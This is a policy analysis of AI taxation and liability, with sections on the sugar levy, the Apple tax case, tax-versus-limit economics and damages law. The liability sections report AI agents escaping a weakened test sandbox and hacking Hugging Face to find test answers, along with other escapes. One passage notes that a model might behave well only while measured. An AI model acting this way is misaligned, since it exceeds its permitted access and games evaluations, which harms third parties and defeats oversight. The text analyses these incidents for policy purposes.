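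Companies began reducing the sugar in their drinks before the levy took effect. *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues, 2020) compared about 210,000 observations of drinks on supermarket websites with the trend before the announcement. When the levy was announced, 51.7 per cent of the drinks it could affect had at least 5 grams of sugar. Seven weeks before it began, the share was 19.5 percentage points lower than the trend predicted. By February 2019 it was 33.8 points lower, and 15.4 per cent of these drinks still had that much sugar. Fruit juices and milky drinks, which were exempt, changed much less. Prices of the sweetest drinks rose by only about a third of the levy, so most of the change came from new recipes and new products.

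The average sugar content of drinks covered by the levy fell by 47 per cent between 2015 and 2024, according to the UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025). Action on Sugar's *New statistics reveal significant sugar reduction* adds that sales of these drinks grew by 13.5 per cent over the same period, while the total sugar in them fell by 39.8 per cent. Brogaard and Vyas cite an estimate that the levy cut purchases by 18 kilocalories per person per day, with nearly 80 per cent of that due to reformulation. The MRC Epidemiology Unit at Cambridge reports, based on dietary surveys, that a year after the levy began children were consuming about 5 grams less sugar a day than expected from earlier trends, and adults about 11 grams less. More than half of the reduction came from soft drinks.

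The levy's effect on obesity is less certain. The government cites independent studies that found improvements, but it also reports that 10.5 per cent of English children aged four and five were obese in 2024–25, the highest figure since measurement began in 2006, apart from a peak during the pandemic. Soft drinks are only one source of sugar, so a tax can change the industry's conduct without solving the problem that prompted the tax.

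The levy changed companies' behaviour because sugar is easy to measure and appears on the label. Drinks sold in Britain must also be bottled there or imported, so the tax office can count litres at either point, and companies cannot use accounting to shift them offshore. Companies could comply cheaply by replacing sugar with sweeteners, and they had two years to do it. The government did not have to establish exactly how much harm a litre of cola does, because grams of sugar were a good enough proxy.

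The levy also has weaknesses. Brogaard and Vyas find that drinks just under the 5-gram line rose from 2 per cent of litres sold to around 8 per cent. The government will lower the line to 4.5 grams in January 2028, nearly ten years after the levy began. Brogaard and Vyas expect this change and the end of the exemption for milky drinks to save only 0.3 kilocalories a day. They also warn that taxing moderately sweet drinks makes the sweetest ones relatively cheaper. HMRC's *Soft Drinks Industry Levy statistics commentary 2026* (2026) shows that about 97 per cent of what companies owe comes from the top tier, which suggests that most makers either got below 5 grams or kept the old recipe and paid.

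### Apple in Ireland

Taxing profits is harder, because much of a company's profit comes from patents, designs, software and brands. The company can decide by contract which subsidiary holds the rights to them, and therefore which one earns the profit.

Two of Apple's subsidiaries held the rights to use its intellectual property outside the Americas. BDO's *CJEU rules Apple must pay EUR 13 billion in State aid case* explains that both were incorporated in Ireland and had branches there, but were not resident there for tax. In 1991 and 2007 the Irish tax authority issued rulings that let the companies attribute most of their profit to head offices outside Ireland. These offices had no staff or premises, and no other country taxed the profit. The European Commission calculated that Apple's tax rate had been as low as 0.005 per cent, or €50 on each million euros of profit (Euronews, 2024).

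The Commission has no power to set a member state's tax rates, so it used the European Union's state aid rules, which forbid governments to favour particular companies. On 30 August 2016 it decided that Ireland had given Apple illegal aid and ordered Ireland to recover the money for the years from 2003 to 2014. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Winding up of the Ireland Apple Escrow Fund* gives the amount as €13.1 billion plus €1.2 billion in interest. Ireland joined Apple in challenging the decision, since low taxes had helped it attract American companies. In 2018 Apple paid €14.3 billion into an escrow account, to be held there until the court proceedings ended.

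The EU's General Court annulled the decision on 15 July 2020. The Commission appealed, and the Court of Justice restored the decision in a final judgment on 10 September 2024 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Tax rulings*, 2024). According to Arthur Cox's *The CJEU draws a line under the Apple State aid saga* (2024), the court held that Irish law required a comparison of what the branches and the head offices actually did. Head offices that did almost nothing could hardly have earned most of the profit. The escrow account closed in May 2025 after paying Ireland €12.677 billion and €1.567 billion (The Irish Times, *Apple’s €14bn escrow account wound down*, 2025). The total, about €14.24 billion, was slightly less than Apple had paid in.

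Apple was identifiable and had plenty to lose, yet the money still took almost nine years to reach the Irish treasury. The escrow account stopped Apple from using the money during the appeals, an advantage the American government did not have in the Google search case. But the Commission recovered only tax that was already due under Irish law. It could not stop a country from openly offering every company a low rate.

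In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to a global minimum tax, under which multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million a year should pay at least 15 per cent in each country where they operate. If a group pays 5 per cent in a tax haven, its home country can charge the other 10, and if the home country does not, other countries where the group operates can. A country can also collect the top-up on local profits itself, as Ireland has done since 2024. The United States never adopted the system, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force there. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from top-up taxes on profits earned outside the country charging the tax, on the ground that the United States has minimum taxes of its own. American groups still owe the top-ups that countries charge on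 profits earned within their borders.

The minimum tax is in force across the EU and in many other countries, but with a large exception for the United States, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. A model's weights are an intangible asset, like Apple's designs. A developer can license the weights to a subsidiary abroad without moving any employees, so a tax on AI profits would face the same difficulty as a tax on Apple's profits.

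### Five ways to tax AI

An AI tax could raise revenue, discourage the use of AI, or both. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out that these aims conflict, because a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax. The soft drinks levy, for example, raised £240 million in its first year instead of the £520 million the government had forecast, because so many companies avoided it by cutting the sugar in their drinks, as the government wanted.

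Most of the proposals for AI aim at revenue, and in the United States they respond mainly to fears about jobs.

A compute tax, charged on the calculations used to train or run a model, is one of the few proposals that could slow the training of more capable systems. The Tax Policy Center objects that it would discourage the training that makes models better, and that the tax base would shrink as training became more efficient. The second problem is more serious for safety, because a developer that needed half as many calculations to reach a dangerous capability would pay half as much tax.

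So far, American politicians have mostly targeted data centres rather than computation itself. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax that Faivre and Cen (*Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) believe is the first in America tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a federal tax based partly on the energy they consume. On 6 August 2026, Senator Ron Wyden circulated a draft that would end existing tax breaks, including one that lets companies deduct the whole cost of equipment at once (Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). These measures would raise revenue and address a local harm. In Ohio, for example, the electricity company AEP told households to expect bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Tax officials can measure electricity use and count computing hardware, much as they can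 count bottles for the sugar levy, but Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move their computing to wherever the tax is lowest.

Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies commonly charge customers by the token. In the summer of 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee introduced a bill to tax large AI companies on either the value of their tokens or their AI revenue, whichever brings in more. The rates would start at 2 and 3 per cent and rise if unemployment exceeded 5 per cent. The money would pay for jobs in construction and care. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Bill Gates also wants a tax on tokens and that Dario Amodei has suggested 3 per cent of the revenue from using models, while admitting that this was not in his economic interest. According to Digital Today,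 the investor Mark Cuban would charge commercial providers less than 50 cents per million tokens. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) call in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* for research into a surcharge at the point of sale, which would mainly protect government revenue as automation erodes other taxes.

A tax at the point of sale is harder to escape than one on profits, because it depends on where the customer is. But a token, unlike a gram, has no fixed size. Developers choose how their models divide text into tokens, so a company could reduce a flat tax per token by using fewer, longer ones. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids this problem.

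The number of tokens used is also a poor measure of danger, since the tax per token would be the same for translating a menu as for writing an attack on a power station. Cuban's version exempts open-source models and models that people run on their own devices, which would make them relatively cheaper. Some users would then move from hosted models to open-weight ones, which are much harder to control. This shift would probably be small at 50 cents per million tokens, but it would be larger if the tax were high enough to change behaviour.

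**Automation.** According to the Tax Foundation, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed ending full tax deductions for investment in equipment and adding excise taxes on technology that automates work, including physical machines. The aim is to protect workers and raise revenue. Faivre and Cen also cite a corrective argument for such taxes from the economists Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue that a company that replaces workers with AI ignores the sales other companies lose when those workers spend less. Defining what to tax is difficult. "What counts as one robot?" asked Douglas Holtz-Eakin, head of the conservative think tank American Action Forum, in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). South Korea avoided the question with its so-called robot tax, which changed an existing tax credit for investing in automation.

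*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) would tax AI services sold to consumers differently from AI that companies use as productive investment, because taxing investment shrinks the economy. It also suggests that taxing the resources AI systems accumulate may become desirable in the longer term. Such a tax would require someone able to collect it from the AI system.

**Windfall profits.** Some proposals would take a share of the gains if AI makes its developers extremely rich. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would collect contributions from the industry, possibly through a tax on profits or revenue, but he has not chosen a mechanism. Sanders announced the most drastic proposal, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, on 18 June 2026. It would make a one-time transfer of 50 per cent of the shares of certain AI companies to a public fund that pays dividends to Americans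 (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Altman met Sanders that month and agreed that the public should own a stake.

Taking shares in the parent company would largely get around profit shifting like Apple's, because the parent's shareholders own the profits wherever its subsidiaries book them. Both proposals aim to raise revenue, and Sanders's could work against safety. A government that owned half of each leading developer would lose money whenever it delayed one of their products, though half the votes might let it order the delay directly.

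**Measured misalignment.** An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals other than those people want it to pursue. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, propose a tax designed specifically for safety:

$$T = R \times M.$$

*R* is the revenue a system earns, used as a proxy for its impact on the world. *M* is its misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be measured by comparing the system with what large numbers of people say they want from the future. A system that earned $10 billion and scored 0.2 would owe $2 billion, and a perfectly aligned one would owe nothing.

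*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) gives an economic reason for such a price. In its model, an AI agent divides a company's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task of its own. The owners lose the output, so they have some reason to care, but they do not bear all the losses if the diversion also harms other companies.

The obstacle is measuring *M*, because a capable model might behave well during the measurement and differently afterwards. The sugar levy avoids this problem, since a drink's sugar content is the same whether or not it is being tested. Revenue is also a poor stand-in for impact, since a model can do serious damage in testing, before it has any customers. Konya and colleagues accept that the tax, which remains a research idea, would affect only developers that respond to market incentives.

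Congress does not appear to have passed any of the federal proposals. Democrats will control the new Congress that begins in January 2027, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. Faivre and Cen note that the Senate can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, while most other bills can require 60 of 100 votes. The president can still veto a tax bill.

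### When a limit is better than a price

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 when an authority should tax an activity and when it should limit the amount of it. If the authority knew everything, either would work equally well, because it could choose the tax that produced the quantity it wanted. The choice matters when the authority does not know how much firms gain from the activity.

In another version of the river example, the first tonne of waste the factories discharge saves them either $150 or $250, with equal probability, and each further tonne saves $1 less than the one before. The factories know which case applies, but the authority does not. With a tax of $100 a tonne, they will stop at 50 tonnes in the first case and at 150 in the second. The authority could instead cap their discharge at 100 tonnes.

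| Harm to the river | Tax of $100 a tonne | Limit of 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Every tonne does $100 of harm | The right amount in both cases | 50 tonnes too many or too few, a loss of $1,250 |
| No harm up to 100 tonnes, then the fish die and a $1 million fishery closes | Needless cleaning in the first case, dead fish in the second | The right amount in both cases |

The authority could save the fish with a tax of $150, but in the first case that tax would make the factories discharge nothing and lose $10,000 by cleaning up harmless waste.

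Weitzman's formula covers harms that rise more gradually. Let *b* be the rate at which the harm from one more tonne rises, *c* the rate at which the saving from one more tonne falls, and σ² the variance of the authority's error about the savings. The advantage of a tax over a limit is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2 (c - b)}{2c^2}.$$

When every tonne does the same harm, *b* is zero. In the example *c* is 1 and the authority is always wrong by $50, so σ² is 2,500 and the tax is better by $1,250, as in the table. If each tonne did $3 more harm than the one before, *b* would be 3 and the limit would be better by $2,500. The formula assumes *b* and *c* are constant, so it does not strictly apply to a sudden threshold. However, a threshold is the extreme case of harm that rises steeply.

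The choice between taxes and limits depends on how suddenly AI's worst harms would arrive and how badly a government might misjudge what developers will pay to keep going. Uncertainty about the harm does not enter the formula unless it is correlated with uncertainty about the savings, so the fact that AI's worst harms are hypothetical is not in itself a reason to prefer limits.

Data centres' demand for electricity probably resembles the first row of the table over most of its range, so a tax suits it. Loss of control over an AI system looks more like the second, because the damage might rise sharply once a model becomes just capable enough to take over other people's computers. Investors who expect enormous returns from the next model could treat even a heavy tax as an ordinary expense. A limit would hold however much they were willing to pay, if the government could enforce it and knew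 roughly where the threshold lay. If the government set the limit too high, it would fail as well, and if the government set it much too low, people would lose useful systems for no gain in safety.

Tradeable permits combine the two approaches by fixing the total and letting firms buy and sell shares of it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes such a scheme to make AI more efficient. It could work well for electricity or carbon emissions, where only the total matters. It would work less well for dangerous capabilities if a single very large training run could produce them, because one rich developer could buy everyone else's permits and carry out that run legally.

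## Liability: the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

A court can award damages without forecasting how much harm AI will do, but it needs a defendant who is legally responsible. It is still unclear whether American law requires OpenAI to pay damages for its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, so it had weakened the safeguards that normally stop such attacks. It meant to keep the agents in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, apparently to find the answers to the test they were taking.

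Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents were active inside the company's systems for about two and a half days. A complaint described in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) alleges that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. The damage was modest. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with hacking tests, though Hugging Face also had to pay for the clean-up.

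Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July but could not tell whose model was responsible. It found out five days later, when OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, observes in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that no practical obstacle to a lawsuit remained, since OpenAI had named itself, had documented its decision to weaken the safeguards and could afford to pay. He still thinks Hugging Face might lose. The company has not sued, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that it would not do so for the time being, although he said there should be a way to hold AI companies accountable for such mistakes.

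### Negligence, defective products, employees and intent

Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). Lawyers can try four established theories.

**Negligence** is the most promising. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company would have taken, and that this caused its losses. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in 1947. If a precaution costs *B*, and leaving it out creates a probability *P* of a loss *L*, then leaving it out is negligent when

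$$B < P \times L.$$

Suppose that better isolation for a test costs $5 million and prevents a 2 per cent chance of a break-in that would cost the victim $20 million. The precaution saves $400,000 on average, so a reasonable company could skip it. Now suppose it also prevents a one in ten thousand chance that escaped agents do $100 billion of damage. That adds $10 million to the average saving, so skipping the precaution becomes negligent. The outcome depends on whether the court counts only the kind of harm that happened or also the much worse harm that could have happened.

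Weil thinks Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI should not have relaxed the safeguards. But relaxing them may have been reasonable, given what OpenAI knew at the time and what it could learn from testing a less restricted model. There is no settled standard of reasonable care for testing such a model, and OpenAI has most of the evidence. Hugging Face also found flaws in its own software that helped the agents get in, and California law reduces a victim's award by the victim's share of the fault.

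OpenAI could not escape liability simply by showing that its competitors were no more careful. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its own models had broken into three websites during tests, and OpenAI's spokesman has complained that the company is being singled out over a problem that every major lab has found. In a 1932 case, tugboats had lost their barges in a storm because they had no radios to receive the forecast. Judge Hand held that the tugs were not excused by the fact that most others also lacked radios, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

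Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, thinks OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent to argue that nobody could have foreseen the breach, but that later defendants could not. He said that proving someone could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

**Product liability** makes sellers pay for harm from defective products, even when the victim is not a customer. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* describes *Raine v. OpenAI*, a 2025 suit in which the parents of a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT claim both product liability and negligence. Product liability fits the Hugging Face breach less well, because in American law it generally applies only once a product is on the market, and OpenAI had not sold or released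 the internal research model that did most of the damage.

**Vicarious liability** makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired, trained and instructed them carefully. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to do well in an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable. But an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a legal wrong. The law places no duties on software, so an AI agent cannot commit a legal wrong, and its developer cannot be vicariously liable for what it does.

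A legislature could change this by giving AI systems legal duties of their own. Even then, Weil expects a gap in liability. He compares the agent to a nightclub bouncer, whose employer is liable if the bouncer breaks a customer's arm while throwing him out, but not if the bouncer leaves the door to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents were pursuing the high score OpenAI had asked for, so OpenAI would probably be liable for them. A developer would probably not be liable for an agent that pursued a goal of its own, picked up by accident in training. Vicarious liability would therefore be weakest against the kind of misalignment that worries safety researchers most.

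**The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act** makes it a crime to "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation, and lets victims sue offenders. Congress wrote it with human intruders in mind. No one at OpenAI appears to have intended the break-in, and a court would probably not treat anything in the model as intent. Calo thinks prosecutors would need to show at least recklessness, which he describes as running the system despite being substantially certain that the crime would happen. A developer that repeats the same kind of test after several escapes comes closer to meeting that standard.

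### What California law changes

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, enacted through AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can sometimes avoid liability by showing that someone else's independent decision broke the causal chain between their actions and the harm. Without the section, OpenAI could have argued that its agents' decisions broke that chain.

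The section does not create a new right to sue, so plaintiffs must still prove negligence or some other wrong. It also lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. OpenAI could therefore use many of the same facts about its agents' independence to argue that the attack was impossible to predict.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit organisation in New York, cited this law when it sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It accuses OpenAI of breaking California's own anti-hacking statute, which applies only to knowing access. To meet this requirement, LASST alleges that the agents knew they had no permission, and that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The second allegation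 is safer because a court could accept it without deciding whether software can know anything.

LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs obtain court orders but not damages, and only if they have lost money or property. LASST was not the victim of the break-in, but it says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the hack, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it allowed a medical association to sue under the same law because its staff had spent time countering an insurer's policy.

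OpenAI has called the suit completely without merit. There appears to have been no ruling on it yet.

If LASST won, the court would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation or causing others to do so. OpenAI could reply that the law already forbids this and that it never knowingly did it. But a company that disobeys a court order can be held in contempt, and proving contempt is quicker than bringing a new case. The order would also apply before another accident happened, whereas damages are awarded only after one.

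### The attorneys general and the FTC

State attorneys general can enforce state consumer law without showing that they suffered a loss themselves. In August, fifteen of them wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that they were under control (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*). Alabama, one of the fifteen, opened a formal investigation on 24 August (Priest, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

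California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Bonta also alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices. By the time of the suit, OpenAI had published 27 cases of losing control of its agents but had told his investigators of more than 80. Many of these may have been minor, and the state does not claim that each was a successful attack.

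The complaint includes an episode from 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, in which an agent got out of its environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until people stepped in. This may be easier to call careless than the July breach, because OpenAI had good reason by then to expect an escape.

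California is seeking a court order, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation by each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counts as one, the two named companies, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, would owe $400,000 between them, which is too little to deter anyone. If each Californian who read a misleading promise about safety counts as a violation, ten million readers would bring the maximum to $50 billion. California's courts have leaned towards counting misleading messages. In 2022, an appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh, most of it for brochures and other printed or online material.

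The state's other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that unreasonably interferes with a right the whole community shares. This claim suits harms that are still mostly hypothetical, because a court can order a company to remove a nuisance before all the possible harm has happened. But it can be slow, and the case that Californian counties and cities brought against lead paint makers in 2000 ended in 2019, with a $305 million settlement.

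Sam Altman has admitted that the Hugging Face incident was a complete error but rejects California's description of it. According to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), he argued that some risks appear only when a system operates in real conditions. He also said that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its product engineers to safety work. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed reports and would keep working with Bonta's office (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK reported on the suit.

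The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. It wants documents about their security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and plans to question senior executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, but it usually cannot fine a company unless the company has broken an earlier order against it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in security tests end up hacking someone (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). The inquiry does not appear to have led to a case so far.

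### Strict liability for frontier developers

Because negligence is hard to prove, Weil wants courts to impose strict liability for developing frontier AI. American courts already do this for blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals, because these remain dangerous even when people take reasonable care. If a keeper's tiger mauls someone, for example, the victim does not have to prove that the keeper was careless.

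He uses the Hugging Face breach as evidence that a substantial risk remains even when a developer is not obviously careless, and that victims would bear this risk under a negligence rule. OpenAI had rules forbidding such conduct, training meant to make its models follow them, and an isolated environment with very limited network access, but the agents still got out.

Critics can object that strict liability would penalise useful tests. Developers have to find out whether a model can attack computers before they release it, and the agents escaped during such a test. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the most frightening option would be to activate a finished system that had never been exposed to the real world. Weil answers that strict liability does not prohibit any activity, and that it gives developers a reason to find the cheapest way to reduce risk. If they are also strictly liable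 for what released models do, skipping a test would save them little. This is mostly convincing, but tests also produce knowledge that other companies and the public use for free, and a developer that pays for every accident without being paid for that knowledge will run too few tests. A government could subsidise them.

A more serious problem is that strict liability discourages disclosure. Hugging Face had records of thousands of events but did not know who was responsible until OpenAI told it. A company that expected to owe millions each time it disclosed an incident would be tempted to keep quiet. In the deterrence condition, raising the sanction *s* may therefore lower the probability *p* of imposing it. Strict liability would work much better alongside a duty to report incidents, with a penalty for concealing an incident that exceeds the damages the company could avoid by hiding it.

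It is also debatable who should pay when a customer misuses a model. Weil supports bills introduced in Rhode Island and New York that start with the conduct of users and intermediaries (companies that adapt the model). If an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong for a human, and no user or intermediary intended it or was careless, the developer pays, however careful it was.

### Punishing near misses

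Compensatory damages match the harm done, so Hugging Face could claim little more than its clean-up costs. But the same agents might have attacked a power grid. Weil wants courts to add punitive damages in cases like this one, in proportion to the risk of harms too large for anyone to pay for.

Suppose a test has a 10 per cent chance of causing a break-in that costs the victim $20 million, and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe whose harm exceeds what the developer could pay by $1 trillion. The expected uncompensated harm is $1 billion per test. Since one test in ten causes a break-in, a court would have to add $10 billion to the damages for each break-in to make the developer take the whole risk into account.

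Weil accepts that the breach may have carried little risk of catastrophe. But he argues that once OpenAI had weakened the safeguards and the isolation had failed, only the narrowness of the agents' goal, which was to get the answers to a test, prevented something worse. He adds that developers cannot guarantee that goals will always be so narrow.

The legal objections are harder to answer. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, so a careful developer would not owe them. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and the award in the example would be 500 times. In a 2007 tobacco case, it held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harm to people who are not parties to the suit, and a catastrophe would mostly harm such people. A legislature could remove the malice requirement,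 but it could not override the Supreme Court's constitutional limits. It might do better to collect the money as a public fine for creating the risk.

The amount would also be guesswork. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01 per cent, the right addition is $1 billion, and nobody can currently tell the two probabilities apart. A corrective tax on dangerous AI would face the same difficulty. And if the first accident is the catastrophe, there will be no earlier case in which to charge for the risk.

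### Harm beyond what a developer can pay

Shavell analysed the incentives of judgment-proof companies in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose a precaution costs $6 billion and removes a 1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion loss, which makes it worth $10 billion to society. A developer that could pay at most $400 billion would save only 1 per cent of that, or $4 billion, so it would not buy the precaution. It would do so only if it had at least $600 billion at stake.

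A developer could pay less in damages than its stock market value suggests. Much of that value comes from investors' expectation of future profits, which would vanish if the developer's model had just caused a disaster.

Negligence can work better here than strict liability. Suppose the precaution lowers the chance of disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and courts would find the developer negligent for not taking it.

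| Expected cost | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| To society | $20 billion | $16 billion ($10 billion of harm plus $6 billion) |
| To the developer under strict liability | $8 billion | $10 billion ($4 billion in damages plus $6 billion) |
| To the developer under negligence | $8 billion | $6 billion |

A developer that takes the precaution must still pay for any disasters under strict liability, so it saves only half of its $8 billion in expected damages. Under negligence, the precaution frees it from liability, so it saves the full $8 billion. This is a real objection to Weil's proposal, but it depends on courts knowing which precautions to demand. If they did not know about this one, the developer would leave it out under either rule.

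### Insurance, pooling and personal liability

Compulsory insurance would let victims collect more than a small developer owns. It can also make developers more careful, because an insurer that must pay for accidents has reason to inspect its customers and charge the reckless ones more. Weil wants the requirement to begin when a developer first uses a model internally, or earlier, since the Hugging Face breach involved no released product.

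A compulsory $10 billion policy would make a large difference for a start-up worth $1 billion, but almost none for the $400 billion developer in the example, which could already pay that much out of its own assets. An adequate policy would have to cover $1 trillion, roughly the capital that all American property and casualty insurers together hold against every risk they cover. Weil acknowledges that some risks are too large or too correlated to insure. House fires mostly happen one at a time, but a flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders on the same day. Insurers can already exclude harm from generative AI by using optional wording that Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered since January 2026.

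The nuclear industry faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s. Private insurers would offer only $60 million per plant, far less than a bad accident could cost, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Today, each large plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the large reactors in the country contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, whoever caused it. With around 95 reactors, that comes to roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides how to handle any remaining damages.

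A pool gives each member a reason to watch the others. If four other developers had to cover the $600 billion that the developer in the example could not pay, the precaution would save them $6 billion on average, so they would press for it. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects its members' plants. AI developers might do the same, although competitors that press each other to delay a model could run into the same antitrust problems as a joint slowdown.

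The cap on liability would be a mistake for AI. If a developer's liability were capped at $16 billion, the precaution would save it at most $160 million in damages, compared with $4 billion without a cap. Nuclear operators can have a cap without becoming reckless because they need a federal licence, and inspectors can shut their reactors down. Congress could copy the pool without the cap, but even the combined wealth of a handful of frontier developers might not cover the worst cases.

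**Personal liability of officers** does not depend on how much the company owns. Fining a chief executive adds little when the bill is a trillion dollars, and companies usually insure their officers or promise to cover their costs. But officers cannot pass on a prison sentence or a ban from running a company to an insurer or their employer.

American law can hold executives criminally liable for food and drug violations that they had the authority to prevent. In 1975, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president on that basis over rats in a warehouse, even though he had delegated the cleaning. He was fined $250, but executives have gone to prison in later cases. No equivalent federal law exists for AI. The closest case so far is a suit by the Florida Attorney General's Office, which names Altman personally alongside OpenAI but concerns ChatGPT's dangers to its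 users rather than the breach. On 28 September, Florida also asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

Officers would probably take the threat of prison seriously, because a trial would ruin them even if the company survived. But the threat might make them too cautious. A manager who could go to prison for a failed test, and who earns little from a successful one, has good reason to cancel tests that are worth running. Penalties for hiding an incident or ignoring a known danger would avoid most of this excess caution, because an honest manager can easily comply.

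None of these fixes makes a developer take the full trillion dollars into account. A fine for omitting the precaution would avoid this problem, as in the example of the substandard chemical tank. Some proposals would instead shield developers from liability in return for certification, which makes sense only if the certificate is hard to get.

### The EU's rules for software

The European Union has strict liability for defective products and has now explicitly extended it to software, including AI systems. The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

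Victims must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release. The developer remains responsible for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to provide security updates needed for safety.

The directive addresses the problem of evidence that Weil describes. Once victims have presented a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Developers can still defend themselves by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the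 scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. This could be a large exception for AI systems whose behaviour their makers cannot explain.

Hugging Face could not have used the directive, because only individuals can claim under it and the model that did most of the damage was not on the market. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. A European who bought a defective AI agent that destroyed his personal files would have a much stronger claim. If the developer were based outside the EU, the buyer could sue the company that imported the product. The directive sets no limit on damages, but it does not require insurance, so a developer may still be unable to pay them.

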